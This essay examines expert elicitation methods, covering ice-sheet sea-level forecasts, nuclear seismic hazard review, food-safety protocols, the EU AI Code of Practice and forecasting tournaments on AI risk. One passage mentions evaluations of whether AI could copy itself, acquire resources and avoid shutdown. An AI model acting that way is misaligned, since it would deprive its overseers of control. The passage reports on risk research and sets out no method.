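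For 2300 on the 5 °C path, the 95% quantiles of the three ice sheets add up to 12.1 metres. The correct 95% quantile of the total, before the addition for continuing losses, is 9.7 metres. It would be 8.2 metres if the ice sheets were independent.

Dependence also matters for 2100. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke recalculated that year's figures in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*. Including dependence left the mean at about 59 cm but raised the 95% quantile from 1.48 to 1.65 metres and the 99% quantile from 2.0 to about 2.6 metres. They also put the chance of a rise above 2 metres at 4.8%. This is hard to reconcile with their 95% quantile, because it leaves only a 0.2% chance of a rise between 1.65 and 2 metres.

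Saeri and colleagues asked no such questions about their 24 AI risks, but the ice sheet study shows that experts can answer them with numbers or by choosing from a verbal scale. The study had no seed questions to test these answers, so their accuracy is unknown.

### How the experts scored

The briefing for the 2018 workshops gives an example of a seed question from the earlier study. The question asked for the average climatic balance (gain or loss of mass) of Iceland's nine main ice caps in 2009/2010, in kilograms per square metre.

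The calibration scores of the 20 remaining experts ranged from about 0.00000001 to 0.52, and eight experts scored above 0.01. The cutoff with the best combined score would have left two experts. Bamber and colleagues instead included all eight, six from the US workshop and two from the European one, so that both workshops had some influence.

The resulting pool had a calibration score of 0.63, compared with 0.13 for an equal-weighted pool of all 20 experts. The score stayed at or above 0.29 when any one expert or seed question was left out. But two experts, numbers 3 and 14, held 58% of the weight, and they disagreed. On the 5 °C path, one's mean estimate was that the ice sheets would add 79 cm to sea level by 2100, and the other's was 43 cm. Both were well calibrated on the seed questions, but that doesn't show which of them was right about the ice.

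These scores treat the 16 seeds as independent, but an unusually warm year, for example, could push several glacier measurements in the same direction. One mistake would then count as several, as in the Dutch dike study. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives a way to estimate the effective number of seeds. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 seeds carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

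If every two of the 16 ice sheet seeds had a correlation of 0.25, they would be worth about seven independent questions by Calleo's formula. With the scores recalculated on that basis, most of the 12 excluded experts would have passed the 0.01 cutoff, and the share of experts 3 and 14 would have fallen from 58% to roughly 30%. The true correlation could be much lower, but this example shows that the choice of experts depends partly on an assumption about the seeds.

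### The estimates

The table shows the rise from the ice sheets since 2000 in centimetres, with the median first and the 90% range in brackets.

| Year | 2 °C path | 5 °C path |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10 (1–27) | 12 (1–38) |
| 2100 | 26 (3–81) | 51 (7–178) |
| 2200 | 72 (5–231) | 130 (5–750) |
| 2300 | 120 (0–426) | 225 (14–988) |

Greenland contributes most to the average rise for 2100, but the extreme outcomes come mainly from Antarctica. In the highest tenth of outcomes on the 5 °C path, the average rise is 194 cm, with 95 cm from West Antarctica, 60 cm from Greenland and 39 cm from East Antarctica.

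Bamber and colleagues then added other causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of warming water and the melting of smaller glaciers. The median total for 2100 on the 5 °C path is 111 cm, with a 90% range of 62 to 238 cm. In their distribution, the chance of a rise above 2 metres is between 5% and 17%, and they recommend that planners consider such scenarios.

#### Equal or performance weights

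Among the eight experts with weight, the weighting made little difference. On the 5 °C path, equal weights would have raised the median for 2100 from 51 to 54 cm and the 95% quantile from 178 to 187 cm. But this comparison leaves out the 12 experts with low scores. With equal weights for all 20, the mean would have been about 94 cm instead of 67 cm. (The mean is the fairest figure to compare, because it doesn't depend on how the processes are correlated.)

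Performance weighting also lowered the forecast in a trial with nine of the 2012 experts, from a mean of 62 cm with equal weights to 34 cm. The seed questions give some reason to prefer the lower figure, but they don't rule out the higher one, since a calibration score of 0.13 is acceptable by Cooke and Goossens's standard. The choice depends on whether people who judge present-day glaciers well also judge the future of the ice sheets well.

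### What changed between 2012 and 2018

The earlier panel's estimate assumed about 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, halfway between the later panel's 2 °C and 5 °C paths. Averaging the later panel's figures for those two paths gives a median of about 38 cm and a 95% quantile of about 130 cm, compared with 29 and 84 cm in the earlier study. By the same rough interpolation, the later panel gave about a one in six chance of more than 84 cm, while the earlier panel gave 5%.

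Bamber and colleagues suggest several reasons. Researchers had published new work on how Antarctica responded to past warm periods, and on "marine ice cliff instability", in which tall cliffs at the edge of an ice sheet collapse one after another. Robert DeConto, one of the scientists behind that theory, was on the panel. Greenland had also continued to lose ice. In 2012 the experts could not say whether the recent losses were a lasting trend or natural variation. By 2018, 18 of the 22 attributed Greenland's accelerating losses largely or entirely to outside causes such as warming. They remained split on West Antarctica, with seven favouring natural variation, seven favouring outside causes and eight giving both equal weight.

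More research had made the experts less certain, which Bamber and colleagues call "negative learning". Becoming less certain can be a reasonable response to discovering a new process. But it also suggests that the first panel's range was too narrow because it had not allowed enough for processes that nobody had yet described, and the second panel's range may be too narrow for the same reason.

### Questions about the present, answers about 2300

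The seed questions test whether experts know how uncertain they are about today's ice sheets and glaciers. Someone who is badly overconfident about measured glaciers is unlikely to be suitably cautious about the year 2200, so a poor score is a reason to doubt their forecasts. A good score is weaker evidence that their forecasts are well calibrated.

Sea level in the far future depends on a few unsettled questions, such as whether ice cliffs collapse in the way the theory predicts. Recent measurements of an ice cap in Iceland don't depend on the answer, so an expert can do well on all 16 seed questions and still be wrong about the process that matters most. If the panel's members have read the same papers, they may all make the same mistake. The Dutch dike study also used ordinary conditions to judge forecasts of extreme ones, but its seed questions were at least about the same water and the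 same model as the forecasts.

The second is that 16 questions hardly test the upper tail. For a well-calibrated expert, on average 0.8 of the 16 true values should lie above the 95% quantile, and 44% of the time none would. Coastal planners rely heavily on that quantile, but the score gives little information about how well experts estimate it.

*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* accepts that expert probabilities are useful when analysts can calibrate them against known data, but notes that such calibration is difficult for phenomena nobody has observed. It also cites Le Cozannet and colleagues, who argue that experts' knowledge is compatible with too many probability distributions to justify choosing one.

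Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke answer such doubts by arguing that scientists may be unable to validate their models against measurements, but "we can validate the experts who assess the uncertainties". This argument is persuasive for 2050, when the ice sheets will still be fairly similar to those the experts have measured, but becomes less persuasive with each later date. The upper figure of almost 10 metres for 2300 combines answers to questions unlike any of the seed questions with correlations that the experts gave for 2100. It is best read as the opinion of eight carefully selected people.

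### How the IPCC used the result

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, had given much lower figures in its Fifth Assessment Report of 2013. For its highest emissions scenario, it estimated the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 at 19 cm, with a "likely" range of 6 to 35 cm. Adjusted to the same warming, the experts' median was 49 cm, and the upper end of their likely range was almost three times the IPCC's.

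In *Iceman Cometh*, an essay for the magazine Resources, Cooke blames the IPCC's procedure. He argues that people who must reach agreement will find it easiest to agree on what is likely, and will neglect the unlikely outcomes that matter most for managing risk. The 2019 study supports his claim that these outcomes matter most. For 2200 on the 5 °C path, the likely range ends at 2.5 metres but the 90% range extends to 7.5 metres, so a planner who saw only the likely range would miss most of the danger.

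The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) kept the elicitation out of its main projections but used it, together with a model of ice cliff collapse, for separate projections labelled "low confidence". From these, it warned that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, citing deep uncertainty about the ice sheets. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke call the term "deep uncertainty" a "fig leaf" for going back to unstructured opinion. But the term seems fair here, because the IPCC gave planners the experts' upper figures and told them that these rested on weaker evidence than the main projections.

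Measurements made since 2018 can't settle who is right. If the ice sheets kept losing mass at the 2000–2010 rate, they would add about 4 cm by 2050. That rise and one six times as large are both inside the experts' 90% range on both paths. New panels can show whether opinion has changed again, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) has repeated the exercise with language models as the experts, but neither provides the missing observations. In a follow-up study, *Ice sheet and climate processes driving the uncertainty in projections*, Bamber and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to a shortage of suitable observations.

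## What regulators ask of expert numbers

The IPCC could publish the ice sheet panel's figures with the label "low confidence". Such a label is less useful to a regulator who has to approve or refuse a nuclear plant, so some regulators have set rules for how experts should arrive at a number. The rules for earthquake risk and food safety are detailed. The European Union asks AI developers to estimate risk but leaves the method largely to them.

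### Earthquakes at US nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear plant owners to address uncertainty when they estimate the earthquake shaking a plant must withstand. They can use a probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates how often shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. The relevant shaking may occur only once in 10,000 years, so measurements alone aren't enough to estimate its frequency.

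In the 1980s, two large studies of seismic hazard at sites in the central and eastern United States relied on experts' assessments. The experts disagreed within each study, and the average results of the two studies also differed significantly. The NRC, the Department of Energy and a research institute of the electricity industry then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better procedure. The committee worked for four years, and its report, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues' *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997), introduced what is now called the SSHAC process. New studies should follow the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

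#### Who does what

In a classical elicitation, as the NRC describes it, experts already have the answers and an analyst extracts them with well-chosen questions. The SSHAC process assumes that experts first need to learn from the data and from each other. In the first phase, evaluation, a small team reviews the relevant data, models and methods proposed in the field. In the second, integration, the team builds its own model of the hazard and of the uncertainty about it.

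Other specialists contribute at workshops. "Resource experts" present data impartially, while "proponent experts" argue for a particular model and defend it against the team's questions. Team members must judge impartially, even when the model under discussion is their own. A member may step out of that role to argue for a model, as long as everyone knows it. If a member can't stop taking sides, the team's leader has to remove them.

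The team expresses its conclusions as a logic tree, which branches wherever there is a choice between defensible models or values, and gives each branch a weight. For example, suppose the team gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two models of how shaking spreads, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two values for the largest possible earthquake. The tree then has four paths, with weights of 42%, 28%, 18% and 12%. If these paths imply that dangerous shaking occurs 1, 2, 4 and 10 times in 100,000 years, respectively, the weighted average is 2.9 times, and 41% of that average comes from the path with the lowest weight.

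#### From a range of views to a range of defensible models

The committee originally wanted a study to represent the range of views in the technical community. In Cooke and Goossens's terms, this is a census. The rule they quote, which gives a lone dissenter a weight of 1/100, comes from the 1997 report. The NRC now wants studies to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it, and its upper and lower limits. The study team still has to consider the wider field's views, but it leaves out models it finds indefensible and explains why.

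The NRC also warns teams against including such models at a low weight just to appear inclusive. Suppose the team in the example above adds a model that none of its members believes, gives it a weight of 1%, and the model implies 100 occurrences in 100,000 years. The average rises from 2.9 to about 3.9, which increases the estimated hazard by about a third.

#### Reviewers and study levels

An independent panel reviews the study from the project plan onwards, because fixing an omission found only at the end may mean repeating most of the work. The reviewers decide whether the team considered the relevant evidence and justified its choices, including choices they would not have made themselves. At the end they write a letter stating whether the study met the requirements.

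There are four levels of study.

| Level | Who builds the model | Contact with outside experts | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A team of about two | Little or none | At least two |
| 2 | A small team | Individual conversations | At least two |
| 3 | Teams of five or more | Workshops | Ideally five |
| 4 | Several experts or small teams, each with its own model | Workshops | Four to seven |

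At Level 4, a facilitator combines the separate logic trees, often with equal weights, and must justify the weights. The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equally reliable. After the Fukushima accident, the NRC asked plant owners to reassess their earthquake hazards, and by 2018 every US nuclear power plant could use a Level 3 study.

The sponsor of a study chooses the level, preferably after talking to the regulator. The choice should depend on the disputed issue's complexity and effect on the result, how strongly specialists disagree about it, and what is at stake at the site. An ordinary building may need only a cheap study. Even a Level 3 or 4 study doesn't oblige the regulator to accept the result, although the NRC thinks it highly unlikely that a regulator would reject one that followed the rules.

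### Why the NRC does not score its experts

None of this involves seed questions, because according to the NRC "there is no quantitative test" to prove that a team has captured the uncertainty correctly, and if there were one, the study would be unnecessary. Confidence in the results has to come from how faithfully the team followed the process and from the reviewers' endorsement.

That is true of the target questions, since nobody can wait tens of thousands of years to check a hazard estimate. But seed questions would test the experts on quantities already measured. For example, before seeing the records, seismologists could estimate the shaking at particular stations in recent earthquakes. Such a test would not make the study unnecessary, just as it didn't for the nuclear accident panels.

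A better argument against scoring is that how well someone judges moderate earthquakes may be a poor guide to how well they judge extreme ones. The ice sheet panel had the same problem. There are also no separate answers to weight at Levels 1 to 3, because the team produces one joint model after months of discussion. The team is supposed to test the models against observations where possible, which provides some of the empirical control that Cooke and Goossens want. But the team's own judgment in choosing and weighting the models remains untested.

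The NRC does take overconfidence and other biases seriously. It worries that experts will adjust their estimates towards a familiar figure, such as the result of an earlier study of the same site. It therefore recommends showing early results only in relative terms, such as multiples of a reference value, so that nobody on the team knows whether the actual hazard is high or low. It also advises teams not to write up their preliminary models in detail, because people become reluctant to change a text they have put effort into.

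These precautions seem sensible. It is harder to accept the NRC's claim that the most effective remedy for bias is to tell experts about it and encourage them to counter it. The nuclear accident panels trained their experts in stating probabilities, and some still did very badly on the seed questions. Open argument may correct one person's mistake, but it is less likely to reveal an error that the whole field shares, and reviewers from the same field may share it too. A SSHAC team could jointly answer a set of seed questions, which would take little work compared with three workshops and would give the regulator some evidence of whether the team's ranges are too narrow or too wide.

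### Three protocols for food safety

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks in food and animal feed for the EU, has not chosen between these approaches. Its *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014) sets out three protocols: the Sheffield method, Cooke's method and Delphi. The Sheffield method is the discussion-based approach behind O'Hagan's SHELF protocol.

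The guidance covers how to frame the question, select the experts, elicit their uncertainty and combine their answers, and it lists "documenting the process" as a basic step. EFSA presents the protocols as models that its scientists can adapt to a particular problem.

The records a reviewer needs depend on the protocol. For Cooke's method, they are the seed questions, their true values and the experts' scores. For a Delphi study, the first-round answers matter most, since later answers may agree only because experts moved toward the median. For a Sheffield workshop, the reviewer needs each expert's answer from before the discussion and the arguments that changed it. If a report gives only the final distribution, a reader can't tell a well-tested estimate from a compromise.

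A full elicitation can be too much work for a minor question, so the courses described in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin et al., 2024) also taught EFSA's staff and experts a semi-formal method for use within an existing working group. Having both methods lets the effort vary with the importance of the question, as SSHAC's levels do.

Health economists have not settled on one method either. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues found no prescriptive guidance for their field and compared five protocols, including the three that EFSA uses. So official bodies agree far more on the need for a fixed, documented procedure than on the need for seed questions.

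### The EU's Code of Practice for AI

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to such models. The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on July 10, 2025, to help providers meet these obligations. Signatories of its *Safety & Security Chapter* must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

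For each risk, signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm". They must use "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods", but the result may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and one of the examples is a single word such as "moderate".

Another example is a table cell that combines a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. A cell of 1–10% and €1–10 billion would cover expected losses from €10 million to €1 billion, so it is less exact than it looks. It also doesn't show how confident the provider is that the true probability lies between 1% and 10%.

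The Code lists expert panels among eight ways to gather background information, next to web searches and market analyses. Providers can choose among these methods, so the Code permits structured expert judgment without requiring it. One could argue that the term "state-of-the-art" implies a requirement, because the Code's glossary defines it as going beyond best practice, and in other fields good practice for estimating a probability without data includes a fixed protocol. A provider could reply that nobody has shown that such protocols work for AI risks. Signatories who rely on a state-of-the-art method must keep a justification for their choice, so the EU's AI Office, which supervises them, can at least ask for the reasons.

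#### Capabilities instead of probabilities

Probability estimates also have a limited role in the final decision. Signatories normally decide whether a risk is acceptable using "tiers" defined by what a model can do, and adding risk estimates is optional. The advantage of such tiers is that testers can measure whether a model solves a certain task, unlike the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure.

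Signatories still need expert judgment, because they must justify why their tiers keep the risk acceptable, and they can't do that with a test score alone. Someone has to judge how many people would misuse the capability, how many of them would succeed and how much harm they would do. If the provider never states those judgments as probabilities, nobody can check whether they are consistent or compare them with later events.

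The Code is much stricter about model tests than about experts' probability estimates. Signatories must make the tests valid and reproducible, employ qualified staff, and usually bring in independent evaluators. Their report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For a probability estimate, the Code requires the result and a justification, but it has no comparable rules on reporting who the experts were, what question they answered or how far they disagreed.

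### What AI developers have committed to

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, sets rules for the scope, contents, publication and external review of "Risk Reports", the written risk assessments it relies on. It has no section specifically about expert elicitation. In the first report under version 3, Anthropic assesses how much catastrophic risk its models pose, given their capabilities and the company's safeguards.

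External review is the closest equivalent in Anthropic's policy to SSHAC's reviewers. Version 3.2 of the policy, dated April 29, 2026, authorised the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of its investors, to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. That makes it harder for the company to pick a lenient reviewer. But the policy provides for review of the reports, whereas a SSHAC panel also watches the experts at work.

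For the other two companies, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, dated September 22, 2025. Both frameworks are based on capability thresholds, such as whether a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The companies can apply these thresholds without eliciting a probability of harm, although experts' opinions about harm influence where they set them.

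### Requirements with and without a counterpart

The table compares requirements from the older fields with the EU Code.

| Requirement | Counterpart in the EU Code |
|---|---|
| A named elicitation protocol (EFSA) | None |
| Separation of advocates from judges (SSHAC) | Partial: providers can assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not run research or products |
| Independent review throughout (SSHAC) | Partial: outside evaluators test the model, but need not review the probability estimates |
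| A record that lets others repeat the work (SSHAC) | For tests of the model; estimates need a justification |
| A full distribution of uncertainty (SSHAC) | Optional, but providers must add a safety margin |
| Updates when evidence changes (SSHAC) | Yes, and usually every six months for a provider's most capable models |
| Seed questions (Cooke's method) | None |

Some of the gaps may exist because the field is young. The SSHAC guidance of 1997 was also general, and the NRC added practical detail only after 15 years of studies. In 2018, the NRC still declined to write detailed rules for other natural hazards, such as floods, because too few people had applied the process to them. An early, rigid protocol for AI could have committed the field to the wrong method. But basic records, such as the exact question and each expert's answer, would be useful under any protocol, so this risk is no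 reason to omit them.

Forecasts that the Code already requires could supply the missing seed questions. For each risk with tiers, signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. They may give these estimates as probability distributions and may draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other providers. Unlike the probability of a catastrophe, such a forecast can be checked against what happens within a few years. The AI Office could collect the forecasts and check how often the stated ranges contained the actual date. The Code doesn't provide for such scoring, but signatories must consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when they set their safety margins.

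These forecasts would be imperfect as seed questions. A provider influences the outcome, since it decides what to build and usually judges for itself whether a model has reached a tier. One unexpected advance could also make many forecasts wrong, so twenty of them might give only as much information as a few independent questions. Someone who predicts capabilities well may still misjudge how often people will use them to cause harm.

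## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its resolved questions

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the same people forecast both AI capabilities over the next few years and the risk of AI disasters over the rest of the century. Some of the short-run questions now have answers, and so far the people who forecast AI progress well don't tend to be more or less worried about AI than the others.

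The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Williams, 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, meaning generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. The other 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

### Debate and rewards

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Later the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the merged groups debated the questions again and revised their forecasts. Participants recall arguing in comment threads with teammates they mostly knew only by username, so the tournament kept some of the anonymity of a Delphi study. Unlike most Delphi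 panels, it offered prizes for persuasive written arguments.

Rewarding accuracy was harder, because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to pay the forecasters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for tournaments of this kind, warns that long-term debates stall because "we lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims". For questions about years after 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and the participants whose predictions of others' forecasts came closest got the highest scores.

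People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. But Hadshar, in an account of the AI forecasts written with FRI, points out that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with each other. Reciprocal scoring measures how well people know what their colleagues believe, so it can't reveal a mistake the colleagues share.

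### The estimates for 2100

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. It counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction. The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
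| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The organisers also asked for the total risk from all causes, which the 2025 survey of 24 AI risks did not ask for. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%.

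The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. They may have had other causes in mind, but medians need not add up even if each forecaster's estimates do. For example, if three forecasters each give 1% to a different one of three risks and zero to the other two, everyone's total is 1% but the median for every risk is zero.

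In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite the rewards for persuasion. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were. The researchers see this as a sign that people look for confirming evidence when nobody will check their answers soon. That may be right, but the pattern would look similar if the danger depended on developments after the short-run questions end.

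The two groups differed in more than expertise. According to a passage of the tournament report that a reader quotes under FRI's announcement, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading threat. Another reader reports that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts' medians therefore come from a self-selected group willing to spend months on the tournament, and other AI researchers might have answered differently.

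### What the first answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and FRI published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI. The next table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened, as reported in FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
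|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Rapid progress in language models raised all four results, so they are not independent. Multiplying the ratios as if they were would favour the experts by a factor of about 65, but if the results amount to a single surprise, the factor is only two to four.

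The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. In all these cases the superforecasters had expected less change than the experts, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate.

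Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so a cautious algorithm was hard to beat. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the one that extended the trend.

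FRI then compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risk. For every risk, including an AI disaster, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant.

### How close these come to seed questions

The resolved questions resemble the seed questions that Cooke and Goossens rate best in their guide. They concerned the experts' own fields, and the answers did not yet exist in 2022.

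The tournament's resolved questions fall short as seed questions for AI risk because those about AI concerned capabilities, not harm. Someone could foresee the Olympiad result and still be badly wrong about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity. That risk depends on whether advanced systems will pursue dangerous goals, how much control people will give them and how well society will defend itself, and a mathematics score is little evidence about any of these. Forecasts about AI and biological weapons can come somewhat closer to harm, because researchers can test in a laboratory whether AI helps novices.

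There are also too few resolved questions to measure skill well. Like the water levels in the Dutch dike study, a few benchmark scores driven by the same progress may provide little more information than one. A participant's overall accuracy also combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. With such a noisy measure of skill, a real link between skill and views on risk could easily go undetected.

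For the same reason, performance weights would not help much here. If accuracy is unrelated to people's risk estimates, giving accurate people more weight has no consistent effect on the pooled estimate, though it could move the estimate by chance if a handful of people held most of the weight.

More questions will resolve in 2030. One, also about capability, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The forecasts of human extinction by 2030 will not help compare the groups. Experts put the probability of survival at 99.98% and superforecasters at 99.9999%, so survival will fit both forecasts almost equally well.

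### Looking for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, FRI recruited 11 people who were "concerned" about AI and 11 who were "skeptical", and asked them to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) calls this an adversarial collaboration. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant worked 31.

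Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates attributed their change to the attention that policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release. FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so neither group's median measures what experts or forecasters in general think.

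#### How a crux works

The main task was to find cruxes, which are questions, usually with an answer by 2030, that would change a participant's estimate for 2100. Nobody can expect a crux to move them in a known direction, because they would then already have moved. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks that a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The average, weighted by how likely each result is, equals the starting estimate:

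0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

For a skeptic who puts the risk at 1%, a similarly informative question might have a 20% chance of raising the estimate to 3.37% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.41%. By FRI's measure, such questions are 5–10% as informative as an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe happens. At least half of each group found a question at least this informative to them.

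The answer to a question can inform both sides without bringing their views closer together, so the researchers also calculated how much each answer would be expected to narrow the gap. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

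This is discouraging for anyone hoping to settle the dispute with seed questions. A question can show which group is more accurate only if the groups answer it differently, and Rosenberg and colleagues note that the tournament's experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments. The benchmark results are a partial exception, but the groups differed there by a factor of only two to four, compared with a factor of eight between their medians for extinction by 2100.

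#### Where the two groups differed

Both groups expected powerful AI. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups were also fairly close on a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, to which the skeptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, but the skeptics didn't expect this until 2450.

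FRI traces part of the dispute to different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned that when a more intelligent species such as humans arrived, less intelligent ones often died out. Both assumptions are hard to turn into questions that can be resolved within a few years.

People can disagree widely about the probability of a risk but disagree less about what to do. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". In the original tournament, experts and superforecasters were asked how to divide an additional $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share.

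### A continuing panel of AI experts

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in the summer of 2025, asks new questions roughly every month for three years, so participants can learn from more than the one set of answers a single tournament gives them. The panel began with 339 experts, according to FRI (2025). FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 of them, collected in August and September 2025. These were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. FRI also put the questions to 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

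In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Karger, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to disagreement between experts. A report that gave only the spread of best guesses, as RAND's did for the bombing panel, would leave out each expert's own uncertainty.

In the second wave, the median expert gave a 60% probability that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize). FRI does not yet seem to have published accuracy scores for the panel, so it is unclear how well calibrated such forecasts are.

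The panel can also show how opinions change. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth wave, which was the first to repeat an earlier question, about AI's effect on human society by 2040. The same wave asked about near-term progress on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and it should be possible to check those forecasts fairly soon.

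Wording remains a problem even for forecasting specialists. After publishing *Introducing LEAP*, FRI had to correct its account of a question about AI progress scenarios. The question had a "metaprediction" framing, in which respondents predict how others will judge the outcome, so their answers are not the same as their own probabilities that a scenario will happen.

### A million market forecasts

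Prediction markets provide much more evidence. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. *The knowability of the future* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, October 2026) covers about a million resolved contracts on four platforms, in 12 subject areas and over periods from hours to years. Overall, the prices were well calibrated.

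The average hides errors in particular fields. *A Study from Tel Aviv University* (Blizovsky, 2026, in Hebrew) reports that markets overestimated the chance of events in military conflicts, international relations and technology, and underestimated it in elections. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports the researchers' caution that good calibration over many forecasts doesn't make any single one certain.

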